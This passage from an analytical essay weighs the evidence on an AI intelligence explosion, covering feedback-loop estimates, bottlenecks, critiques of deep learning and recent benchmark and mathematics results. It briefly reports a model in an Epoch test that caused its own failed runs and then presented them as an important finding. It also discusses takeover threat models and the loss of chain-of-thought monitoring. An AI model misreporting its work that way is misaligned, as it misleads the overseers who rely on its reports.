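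This is good evidence that a technology slows down unless its inputs grow, but weaker evidence against an explosion, in which better AI would supply more of the inputs itself. In those 43 years the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times and research effort doubled about four times, so each doubling of transistors took roughly 14% more research than the last. Suppose chips had done the research, and each doubling of transistors had also doubled the research force. The first doubling would have taken 24 months, the second about 14 and the third about 8. Real chips could not have done this, because semiconductor research also needs laboratories, equipment and factories. But in this best-known case of diminishing returns, the returns fell slowly enough that a full feedback loop would have overcome the decline.

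Whether ideas are getting harder to find can also depend on how one measures progress. An OECD report uses the example of American maize between 1980 and 2008. Research effort stayed about the same, and yields rose by 1.5 bushels per acre each year, from about 100 to about 150. The annual growth rate fell from 1.5% to 1%, which Bloom's group would count as falling research productivity. Critics reply that the same effort produced the same number of extra bushels every year.

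Walsh, like Chalmers, raised this problem for intelligence itself, since exponential growth on one scale is a straight line on a logarithmic one.

The same problem affects Thorstad's argument that exponential growth in computing has produced only linear gains in performance. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues that covers chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs. Transistor counts grew 33-million-fold in fifty years, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. However, the Elo ratings for chess and Go are logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above another expects to score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, whatever their level, so a linear rise in rating means exponentially better odds.

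Thorstad challenged supporters of an explosion to name a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially. Of Thorstad's five arguments, this is the one that later evidence has weakened most. METR has since supplied such a measure, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, which Tadepalli reports has doubled every four to seven months. The length therefore grows by a factor of 3.3 to 8 a year, roughly as fast as training compute or faster.

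### How strong the loop is now

The futurist Ramez Naam (2026) estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop of AI improving AI would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone cause an explosion. He still expects very rapid progress, and says that he could be wrong.

Naam's estimate draws on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose own calculation multiplies three quantities:

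- The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency relative to the growth of research inputs. Both have roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of 1.
- The response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5. This means that algorithms 2.7 times as efficient add about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).
- The response of research to capability is the proportional rise in research effort that one more ECI point brings. There are almost no direct data on it.

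The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1. Given the first two values, that requires each ECI point to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the real figure at about 9% a point. In early 2025 there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster, but by spring 2026 engineers at Anthropic reported that it made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above the model Anthropic released in early 2025, so the fourfold gain works out to about 9% a point, compounded. At that rate, the loop has a strength of about 0.56, a little over half of what an explosion would require.

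Naam's gap is much larger. If the other two values stay the same, a loop five to ten times too weak means that those 16 points multiplied research effort by only 1.3 to 1.6. That is possible, since Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* cites OpenAI data in which each researcher used 124 times as many tokens but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments.

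Measuring the ECI in different units would not change the result, as Cunningham and colleagues explain. If one new unit equalled ten ECI points, the second quantity would be ten times smaller and the third ten times larger, so the product would stay the same. A more serious objection to using the ECI is that its points may not all be worth the same amount of research. If the first eight of the 16 points added nothing and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain, each of the later points would be worth about 19% rather than the average of 9%, and the loop would already be strong enough. The index also combines test scores, which may not measure the judgement that research requires.

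The result depends just as much on how fast algorithms are improving, which nobody outside the companies knows well. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5 to 10 times a year. The table keeps their other values fixed:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small training runs) | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 2.5 times (the largest runs) | 0.83 | 0.47 |
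| 3 times (the value they use) | 1 | 0.56 |
| 10 times (including later training) | 2.1 | 1.18 |

At the lowest estimate, the loop is about a fifth as strong as an explosion requires, and at the highest it is above the threshold. The estimate in the last row may be too high, because research inputs have probably grown faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

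Tadepalli uses METR's task lengths instead of the ECI and reaches a less sceptical result. In this model, an explosion requires AI progress both to increase the share of research tasks that AI can do and to get more work out of each chip on the tasks it already does. Each has a rate of return, the number of times it doubles when total research effort doubles, and both returns must be above 1. Tadepalli's best estimates are 3.45 for the first and 1.07 for the second, which is just above the threshold. An explosion happened in 49% of simulations that varied all the inputs within their plausible ranges. That share was zero where efficiency improved most slowly and 85% where it improved fastest.

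Naam's figure is a defensible reading of poor data, but it can't support a strong conclusion, because small changes in uncertain inputs move the feedback loop from far too weak for an explosion to strong enough for one.

### When some of the work stays slow

Thorstad argues that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth. If AI did 80% of research work ten times as fast but did not speed up the other 20%, a project that used to take 100 days would take 28 days, 8 for the faster work and 20 for the rest. Research as a whole would go about 3.6 times as fast, and even infinitely fast AI could not make it more than 5 times as fast.

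| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI ten times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | No limit on AI's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Once AI is fast, widening its share of the work matters much more than making it faster. Some of the work people still do is hard to hand over. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives the example of negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has yet digitised. Open-ended research is also hard to hand over. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a test in which agents received the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference, and the human researchers graded their attempts. The agents built the experimental set-ups but did badly at the research. They did not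 respond to feedback and persisted with approaches that were plainly failing.

The 80% example also assumes, in the sceptics' favour, that every project needs fast and slow work in fixed proportions. Researchers can often do more of the fast work to reduce the slow work, for instance by analysing old results more thoroughly before asking an expert to judge a new plan. Tadepalli's formula allows for moderate substitution of this kind. If AI can do the same 80% of tasks, the ceiling rises from 5 times to about 62 times, although getting near it would take an enormous amount of AI labour. Tadepalli's model can produce an explosion even if AI never learns to do everything, provided that the share left to people shrinks fast enough.

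A 3.6-fold speed-up would fall well short of an explosion, but it would still fit ten years of research into less than three.

### Whether more researchers can replace experiments

Experiments may be the hardest part of research to speed up, because most of them need chips. If AI provided a million extra researchers but no extra chips, progress would depend on how far they could replace experiments with reasoning.

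Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If σ is above 1, researchers can largely make up for a shortage of computing. If it is below 1, the shortage eventually stops them. As an illustration, suppose labour and computing matter equally at first, and a company gets 100 times as much labour with the same chips:

| σ | Increase in useful research |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | about 35 times |
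| 1 | 10 times |
| 0.5 | about 2 times |
| 0 | none |

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to researchers' pay, the companies bought much more of it per employee. The size of that response gave σ = 2.58, which would make an explosion possible.

Whitfill and Wu then accounted for the fact that experiments near the scale of the largest models need more compute as those models grow. A company with 300 units of research compute, whose largest training run takes 100, can run three full-scale experiments. If it later has 1,500 units but its largest run takes 1,000, it has five times the compute but only enough for one and a half. When they counted these experiments instead of raw compute, their estimate of σ fell to about zero. At that value, extra researchers would achieve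 nothing without more chips, and a software explosion would be very unlikely.

The data are too limited to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They had no direct record of research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. The exact ratio would not matter if it had stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu warn that the second result could be badly wrong if it changed much.

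Those who expect an explosion reply that better researchers waste fewer experiments, because they can choose more promising ideas, design cleaner tests and learn more from small models. If AI could predict full-scale results from runs a thousandth of the size, the same chips would support a thousand times as many useful tests. Whitfill and Wu's model does not rule this out, since it holds the skill of extrapolating from small runs constant, and AI might keep getting better at it. However, some algorithms help only in large training runs and look useless in small ones.

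The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI is now best at, in which many results come from persistence and from connecting distant ideas. Noah Smith quotes him in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026) as expecting each automated researcher to do about 50 times as much work a week as a person. But testing a new training method may take thousands of chips for weeks, whereas a mathematician can check a proof on a few.

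Naam doubts that large numbers of agents help much with hard problems. Eth and Davidson's illustrative model assumes that twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. In the OpenAI data, 124 times as many tokens went with 1.6 times as many experiments. If that pattern continued, each doubling of output would take about a thousand times as many tokens. However, the researchers may have lacked the chips to run more experiments, and the extra tokens may have made each experiment better. That would support the idea of a computing bottleneck without showing that agents are poor researchers. Large numbers of agents have also solved at least one hard problem, the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that took about 10,000 of them 88 hours.

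Experiments also take time. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), shows that capability cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the time each round of improvement takes rapidly approaches zero. If every round took at least a week, growth could still be faster than exponential, but capability would never become infinite.

The sceptical argument about experimental computing has held up best. Tadepalli's figure of 49% leaves it out, and including it would probably lower the chance of a software explosion. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill find that the debate rests on shaky data and assumptions, and they call for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could give its teams random amounts of labour and computing and compare their progress. A cheaper option would be to ask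 managers how much more they could do with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both.

### Physical and computational limits

Growth cannot continue forever in a finite world, and Thorstad expects resources and the laws of physics to slow AI progress. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing in more of them creates heat that is hard to remove. These problems have made chips harder to improve, but computing for AI has kept growing so far because companies can buy more chips and use them better.

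Walsh also points to limits from the theory of computation. Some problems are undecidable, meaning no program can solve every case, however fast the computer. For others, the work grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If a program has to check every possible selection from a list, each extra item doubles the work, so a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items. Yampolskiy (2015) also examines how limits on computation restrict self-improving software.

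These limits are real, but they seldom restrict what a system can do in practice. For example, a program can find a good delivery route without proving that it is the best. Walsh acknowledges that AI mostly works this way, but adds that some problems are too hard even to approximate well. People face the same limits and cannot solve undecidable problems either.

A ceiling on intelligence therefore matters only if it is low. Walsh sees no reason to think human intelligence is close to the limit, but also little reason to think the limit is far above it. The second point is hard to accept, because the human brain had to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts. A data centre has neither restriction, and Walsh himself expects the physical limits on machines to be much looser than those on brains. Chess and Go programs passed the best humans and kept improving, so the human level was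 not close to a ceiling in those games.

A high ceiling also does little to slow early growth. Suppose a capability doubles every year at first and slows as it approaches a ceiling a thousand times above where it started. After five years it has grown 31-fold, compared with 32-fold without a ceiling. After eight years it has grown about 200-fold instead of 256-fold. The ceiling does not halve the result until around the tenth year. A society that could not cope with a 30-fold increase would be in trouble long before the ceiling slowed growth much.

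### Catastrophic risk without an explosion

Thorstad thinks that doubts about an explosion weaken the best-known argument for human extinction by AI. In that argument, which Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed, one system improves so quickly that nobody can stop it. Slower progress would give rival systems time to catch up and people time to react. Anyone who still predicts a catastrophe has to explain how a less overwhelming system would cause one, and why safety work on today's AI would still apply to much later designs.

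The objection about later designs is much weaker now, because the systems that worry people are direct successors of those already in use. Thorstad is right that the other objections need answers, but they concern how a catastrophe would happen, and slower growth does not rule out a catastrophe. Several competing systems could each attack power grids or help design a pathogen, and competition could make their developers less careful. AI can also improve quickly without what people usually call an intelligence explosion. Smith points out that in about three years it went from failing at simple addition to solving problems that no human mathematician had been able to solve.

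## The view that deep learning lacks something essential

Some critics of the step-by-step view have a more basic objection than diminishing returns. They think that deep learning, or at least the language models built with it, lacks an ability that general intelligence requires. If they are right, larger models and faster research would only improve what AI can already do.

The best-known critics of deep learning disagree about what it lacks. Yann LeCun, who helped invent the networks behind modern image recognition, says language models do not understand the physical world and do not learn from new experience. The psychologist Gary Marcus says neural networks do not apply abstract rules reliably, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts that they form the same concepts as people. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, says neural networks learn too inefficiently. Evidence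 against one of these claims may not count against the others.

### Models of the physical world

Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun left Meta to build "world models" and thinks large language models are a dead end. In October 2026 he said in Seoul that language is easy for machines and the real world is hard, according to 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). His evidence is that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, while no company has built a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could. He accepts that language models are very good at programming and mathematics, which he attributes to both involving predictable sequences, unlike most of what happens in the world.

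In lectures, LeCun has supported this view with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 megabytes a second, which comes to about 10^14 bytes. A leading language model trained on 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each has received about the same amount of data, but nearly all of the child's data is about the physical world. However, much of what the eyes take in is repetitive, and people born blind become just as intelligent without it. The amount of visual data therefore can't be what matters, although people may learn some of the same things through touch and movement.

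LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *AMI Labs ou l'ambition d'une IA qui comprend le monde* contrasts it with generative models, which are designed to reconstruct every detail of a scene. When a glass falls off a table, it is possible to predict that it will break, but not where each splinter will land. In JEPA, one network turns a scene into a list of numbers meant to capture its important features, and a second network predicts the list for the next scene. Training reduces the gap between the predicted list and the real one. If the first network produced the same list for every scene, the predictions would be perfect but useless, so developers have to add a rule that makes the lists differ between scenes. A robot could then use the model to predict the results of possible actions and choose the action with the best one.

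Recent robot tests partly support LeCun. In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis had nine language models write code to control a simulated humanoid robot. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine got full marks for steering around packages in a warehouse, and that GPT-6.2 Astra could play a toy piano. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and they placed only five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. In a separate experiment, seven of the models broke a dish after reading that it was fragile.

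Some of these failures may come from the software that connects the model to the robot. In another experiment, Astra used two real robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in five of ten attempts with the original controls and in all ten with better ones, and the typical time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. Language models are also improving quickly at this kind of work. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, while its predecessor scored 27.6%. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, the newer model beat most systems built specifically to control robots.

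LeCun is right about the weaknesses of today's models, but it is hard to call a method a dead end when its score more than doubles from one release to the next. His view also gives little reassurance about catastrophic risk. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he has "zero concerns" about human extinction, but a model does not need physical skills such as handling dishes to break into a power company's computers.

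### Learning after deployment

LeCun also says that language models have no lasting memory of their experience, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. Developers normally freeze a model's parameters before they release it. An agent can save notes about what it notices and read them later, but this doesn't change the network. The agent therefore needs its instructions every time, whereas a new employee who needs a page of them in the first week may need none by the third month, because the work has become a habit.

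Epoch AI tested whether models learn from experience by having them repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a complicated board game. The July issue of *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports little evidence that they did. In the October issue, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report results for Slay the Spire, a strategy video game. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games at the basic difficulty but only 17% at the hardest, where top human players win an estimated 85%. Those players have had years of practice, and the test does not show how well Astra would play if it could learn from as many games.

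Developers can retrain a model on records of its own work. This learning is slow and centralized because it happens at the company between releases, and Erden objects that training on new material can damage old knowledge. Retraining may still be enough for progress towards ASI. A company that collected experience from a million agents and retrained its model every two months could improve the model quickly even if no single agent learned anything while working.

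### Reliable abstraction

In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Marcus gave a simple example of the difficulty networks have with rules. Suppose a network learns to copy binary numbers, but every training example is even and so ends in 0. A person who sees 0010 become 0010 and 0100 become 0100 will infer a rule with a variable in it, "whatever goes in comes out", and guess that 0111 becomes 0111. A simple network tends to answer 0110, because it learns each of the four digits separately and the connections that produce the last digit were only trained to output 0.

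Marcus concluded that AI needs built-in machinery for rules and variables. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) he proposed hybrids that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, stored knowledge and models of the world. By 2025 he thought events were proving him right. He argued in an essay that reasoning models such as o3 owed part of their success to writing and running ordinary computer code, which handles variables perfectly. That is a fair point about why today's agents work as well as they do, but it also makes the missing machinery look less fundamental, because developers supplied it by giving a language model a tool that had existed for decades.

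Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* offers more direct support for hybrids. They built a symbolic program with no neural network and tested it on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. When they combined it with the neural system that won the 2025 contest, the combination scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, and they report that it beat either method alone. But large neural models now score above 90% on the same test, so symbolic methods seem to make reasoning much cheaper but not to be necessary for it.

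Mitchell questions what a correct answer shows. If "abc" changes to "abd", most people say that "ijk" should change to "ijl". In 2024, Martha Lewis and Mitchell tested such puzzles with a shuffled alphabet, which was printed in full for reference. People did about as well as with the normal alphabet, while the GPT models of the time did much worse, which suggests that the models had relied on the familiar letter order. In a 2025 paper, *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, Claas Beger, Mitchell and colleagues asked newer models to state the rule behind each answer. The best models matched human accuracy on puzzles presented as text, but their rules often relied on surface features and captured the intended idea much less often than people's did.

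The same weakness appeared in the spring of 2026, when the ARC Prize Foundation studied 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 at unfamiliar games. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes how the models mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris. GPT-5.5 likened one game to Breakout and wasted its moves looking for a ball. In another game, Opus 4.7 worked out that one action turned a bucket and another poured paint, but never inferred that it had to line up the bucket before pouring. Both models scored below 1%, but by September a newer model had almost solved the test.

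### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet's objection starts from a definition. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can buy skill with enough data or build it in by hand. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the weights given to different tasks, the contribution of one task is roughly:

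intelligence shown = generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty measures how far the task differs from what the system has practised. Priors are the relevant knowledge it started with, and experience is the relevant information it received while learning. Suppose two students reach the same standard at a game, with a difficulty of 0.6 and priors of 0.2, but one needed experience worth 0.1 and the other needed 1.0. The first scores 0.6/(0.2 + 0.1) = 2 and the second scores 0.6/(0.2 + 1.0) = 0.5, so the first is four times as intelligent by this measure.

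The ARC-AGI tests are designed to limit the role of priors and experience so that a high score has to reflect intelligence. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and can be counted. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of 135 small games with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan how to win.

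ARC-AGI-3 also measures efficiency directly. For each level, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula:

score = (human actions / AI actions)²

The human figure comes from the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. If that person needed 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. A score never exceeds 100%, and later levels count for more. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.37%. In July Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, and the scores have continued to rise:

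| Test | Recent top score | Model and date |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 97.5% | Claude Opus 5, July 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 95% | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3, same set-up for every model | 81.2% | Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3, developer's own set-up | 100% | GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 |

The first score comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, the second from Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*, and the last two from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Small systems have also improved. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 in the annual contest, where programs must run offline, rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25%.

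The scores in the two ARC-AGI-3 rows differ because the set-ups handle memory differently. In the common set-up, a model carries only its own written notes from one move to the next. The developer's set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% in the common set-up and 100% in the developer's. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet said in July that he objects to software made for the test but accepts general settings that every customer can use. The 100% score is valid by that standard.

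ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra had already used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. It did this by writing each game's rules as short logical statements in its own notation and planning with them. That is close to what Marcus said networks could not do without built-in machinery. The low action count also answers much of Mitchell's worry, at least for small games, because a player using the wrong rules would have wasted moves.

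However, the score counts only the actions a model takes within a game. Chollet's formula would also count any relevant practice during training as experience, and nobody outside the companies knows how much there was. Opus 5 was the first big success, and Anthropic developed it after the format became public. Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, and it did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. The models may therefore have become efficient at learning one type of game without becoming equally efficient at learning everything else.

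The ARC Prize Foundation now thinks the remaining gap between AI and people is in invention. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones. The change follows from the foundation's purpose of finding out what people can still do that AI cannot, unlike the new tests that critics of AI have often adopted once models passed the old ones.

### A proof that learning cannot work

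The strongest claim of this kind is mathematical. Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offered a proof that nobody can produce human-like intelligence by learning from data in any practical amount of time. The proof has four steps:

1. Imagine an engineer who can draw perfect examples of situations and of how people behave in them. The engineer has to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, whose behaviour is appropriate slightly more often than chance. If 5 out of 100 possible replies are appropriate, chance is 5%, so even 6% might be enough.
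2. Now take a different problem. Someone supplies examples and promises that either a short program fits all of them perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The problem is to say which. Earlier work by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara implies that this is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would also give a fast method for thousands of famous hard problems.
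3. Suppose the engineer had a fast learning method. Anyone could run it on the examples from the second problem and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat chance, a perfect program must exist, and if it did not, there is none.
4. The learning method would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly. Most experts believe that this is impossible, so the learning method cannot exist.

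Van Rooij and colleagues concluded that any AI built in the near future can be at best a "decoy" of human thought.

Michael Guerzhoy replied the same year in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, arguing that the third step is the weak point. The examples in the second problem can follow any pattern, including ones designed to be as hard as possible to learn. A method for learning human behaviour has to work only on human behaviour, and the proof doesn't show that human behaviour contains the hard patterns. To repair the argument, someone would need to define "human-like" mathematically and account for the fact that each learning system learns some patterns more easily than others.

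Handwritten digits have strokes and loops, and a small network learns to read them in minutes. If someone instead labelled pictures by an arbitrary secret rule, finding a short program that predicts the labels could be hopeless. A proof that ignored this difference would also rule out learning to read digits, so the reply succeeds. Van Rooij and colleagues proved that no method can quickly learn every possible pattern, which few people had expected any method to do. Their theorem leaves open whether deep learning can reach human-level intelligence.

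### What the mathematical results refute

Four results from 2026 are a severe test of the idea that models trained on human text cannot reason beyond it:

- In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only barely faster than n. In May an OpenAI model found arrangements in which it grows as a fixed power of n greater than 1. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*.
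- The problem 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of short conditions. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the work must grow exponentially with n. Models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October by finding faster algorithms. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.
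- In November Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that governs how evenly the prime numbers spread out. The computer-checked proof had 17.4 million lines, which Anthropic has since used Claude to cut to 76,000, according to thezvi, in *AI #196*.
- For a square of numbers with a and b above c and d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can find the determinant of a large square quickly. In the same month, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, a statement known as VP ≠ VNP. Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, described them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

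None of these proofs was in the training text, and the first two contradicted what most specialists believed. Anyone who still says that language models only repeat or rearrange what people have written has to explain where the proofs came from.

The results also count against LeCun's 2023 argument that errors must build up as a language model writes. If each line of a proof had an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, a proof of 17.4 million lines would be free of errors about once in 36 million attempts. Claude produced such a proof because the proof checker rejected bad lines, which the model could then correct.

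LeCun already accepts that language models are strong in mathematics, so a proof found by a model does not refute his main claim. It does not refute Chollet's either, because a proof does not show how much data and computing the model needed to find it.

### Work without an answer key

AI does well in mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in every 1,000 attempts. With 5,000 attempts and a perfect checker, it will find a correct solution about 99% of the time. If the checker is instead a judge who approves 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, nearly all of the roughly five correct answers will pass, but so will about 250 wrong ones. An approved answer picked at random will then be right only about 2% of the time, even though the model is equally capable.

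Training has the same weakness, because it rewards whatever the judge approves. Mathematicians have also usually stated the problem exactly before the model begins, whereas much of the difficulty in other jobs is working out what the problem is.

Epoch AI has tested models on work of this kind, using tasks from its own research and publishing. Mantell and Stewart describe the October round, which covered 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research planning. Six models each had one attempt at each task, without human help. Each was given a workspace, a Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. Graders marked the work against the standards for Epoch's own staff, where 100% means that Epoch could safely hand over the task.

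*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, 65%. They did better on coding and data analysis than on work that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of the runs produced none, then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style but drew a graph with far too much on it. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

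*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65% in the November round, although the two have nearly the same score on Epoch's index of benchmarks. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the contractor level in analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for any plan to let models judge their own training.

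This is a small test run by one organisation with its own tastes, and with only one attempt per task, luck could affect the results. It is still better evidence about ordinary professional work than a proof is. Other tests support the same conclusion. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that on ShellBench, which gives agents personal tasks involving email, calendars and bills, the best model succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks. The agents overlooked the need to collect a child from school 79.5% of the time. thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* criticises GPT-6.2 Astra for often failing to tell what the user wanted, even though it solves extremely hard problems.

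Those gaps may not last. Fable 5.1 became good enough at basic charts for Epoch to drop that task from the test and partly automate it. The One Useful Thing blog post *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes Fable 5.2 as "almost" AGI on a definition limited to intellectual work at a computer, with weak spots that are harder to describe than the simple errors of earlier models. If deep learning could never acquire judgement, scores on such work should level off, but so far they have been rising.

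### Whether a new idea would break the chain

A critic who is right that deep learning lacks some ability can still favor extending it over replacing it. An extension keeps networks that learn by gradient descent and adds something to them, such as a memory, a proof checker or a different training goal. A replacement would do without such networks or give them only a minor role. By this standard, the reasoning models of the last two years are an extension, and so was the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models.

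LeCun's world models are deep networks too. He rejects next-word prediction as the route to human-level intelligence, but according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur, his company now presents world models as a complement to language models. Marcus wants to add symbols to networks. Chollet co-founded Ndea, a company that uses deep learning to guide a search for programs. If any of them is right, scaling up today's language models will not be enough to reach ASI, but machine learning could still lead to it. Erden's call for a different design is a much deeper challenge.

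Genewein and colleagues treat a paradigm change as one of four routes from AGI to ASI. It could happen alongside the other three, which are scaling, groups of agents and self-improvement. They observe that most gains in algorithmic efficiency have come from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer. An automated researcher is likely to find small changes first, so past progress doesn't show that AI could find a new paradigm.

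If ASI needs a new principle, the claim that present methods are sufficient is literally false. But present methods would still lead to ASI step by step if they produced an AI that can do research and that AI discovered the principle. In that case, deep learning's inability to produce ASI directly would not have been a good reason to dismiss the danger.

Whether AI could find the missing ability on its own depends on which ability it is. A system can design something that does what the system cannot, as engineers who cannot fly design aircraft. A language model with no intuitive understanding of physical objects might invent a better way for robots to learn about them, and a model that needs trillions of words of training text might find an algorithm that needs far fewer. But if AI lacks the ability to invent, people would have to work out how to add it.

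The evidence on whether AI can invent new ideas is mixed. The algorithms for 3-SAT were new and most experts had thought them impossible, so AI can find ideas that people had missed. In Epoch's research tasks, however, models mostly recycled existing ideas. A new paradigm is also harder to recognise than a new algorithm, because it often starts worse than the old one. Neural networks did worse than other methods on many tasks for years before they won the main image-recognition contest in 2012. An automated laboratory that kept only changes that quickly raised scores would have discarded them. To avoid that, it would have to use scarce chips to test ideas with poor early results, and choosing which to back takes a kind of judgement that models still lack.

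A new paradigm would make AI harder to forecast and possibly harder to control. Progress could stall for years, then jump once someone found the missing idea. Developers now watch for deception partly by reading the reasoning that models write in words. A system that planned in JEPA's lists of numbers would leave no such record, and safety researchers might have to start again just as its abilities were growing fastest.

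## The view that capable AI will still change the world gradually

AI could acquire every ability its critics say it lacks and still take decades to transform the economy, because a capable model has little effect until people use it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI's capabilities to keep rising indefinitely. They call AI "normal" because they consider it comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed most of life, but slowly enough for people to adjust.

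### Four stages at different speeds

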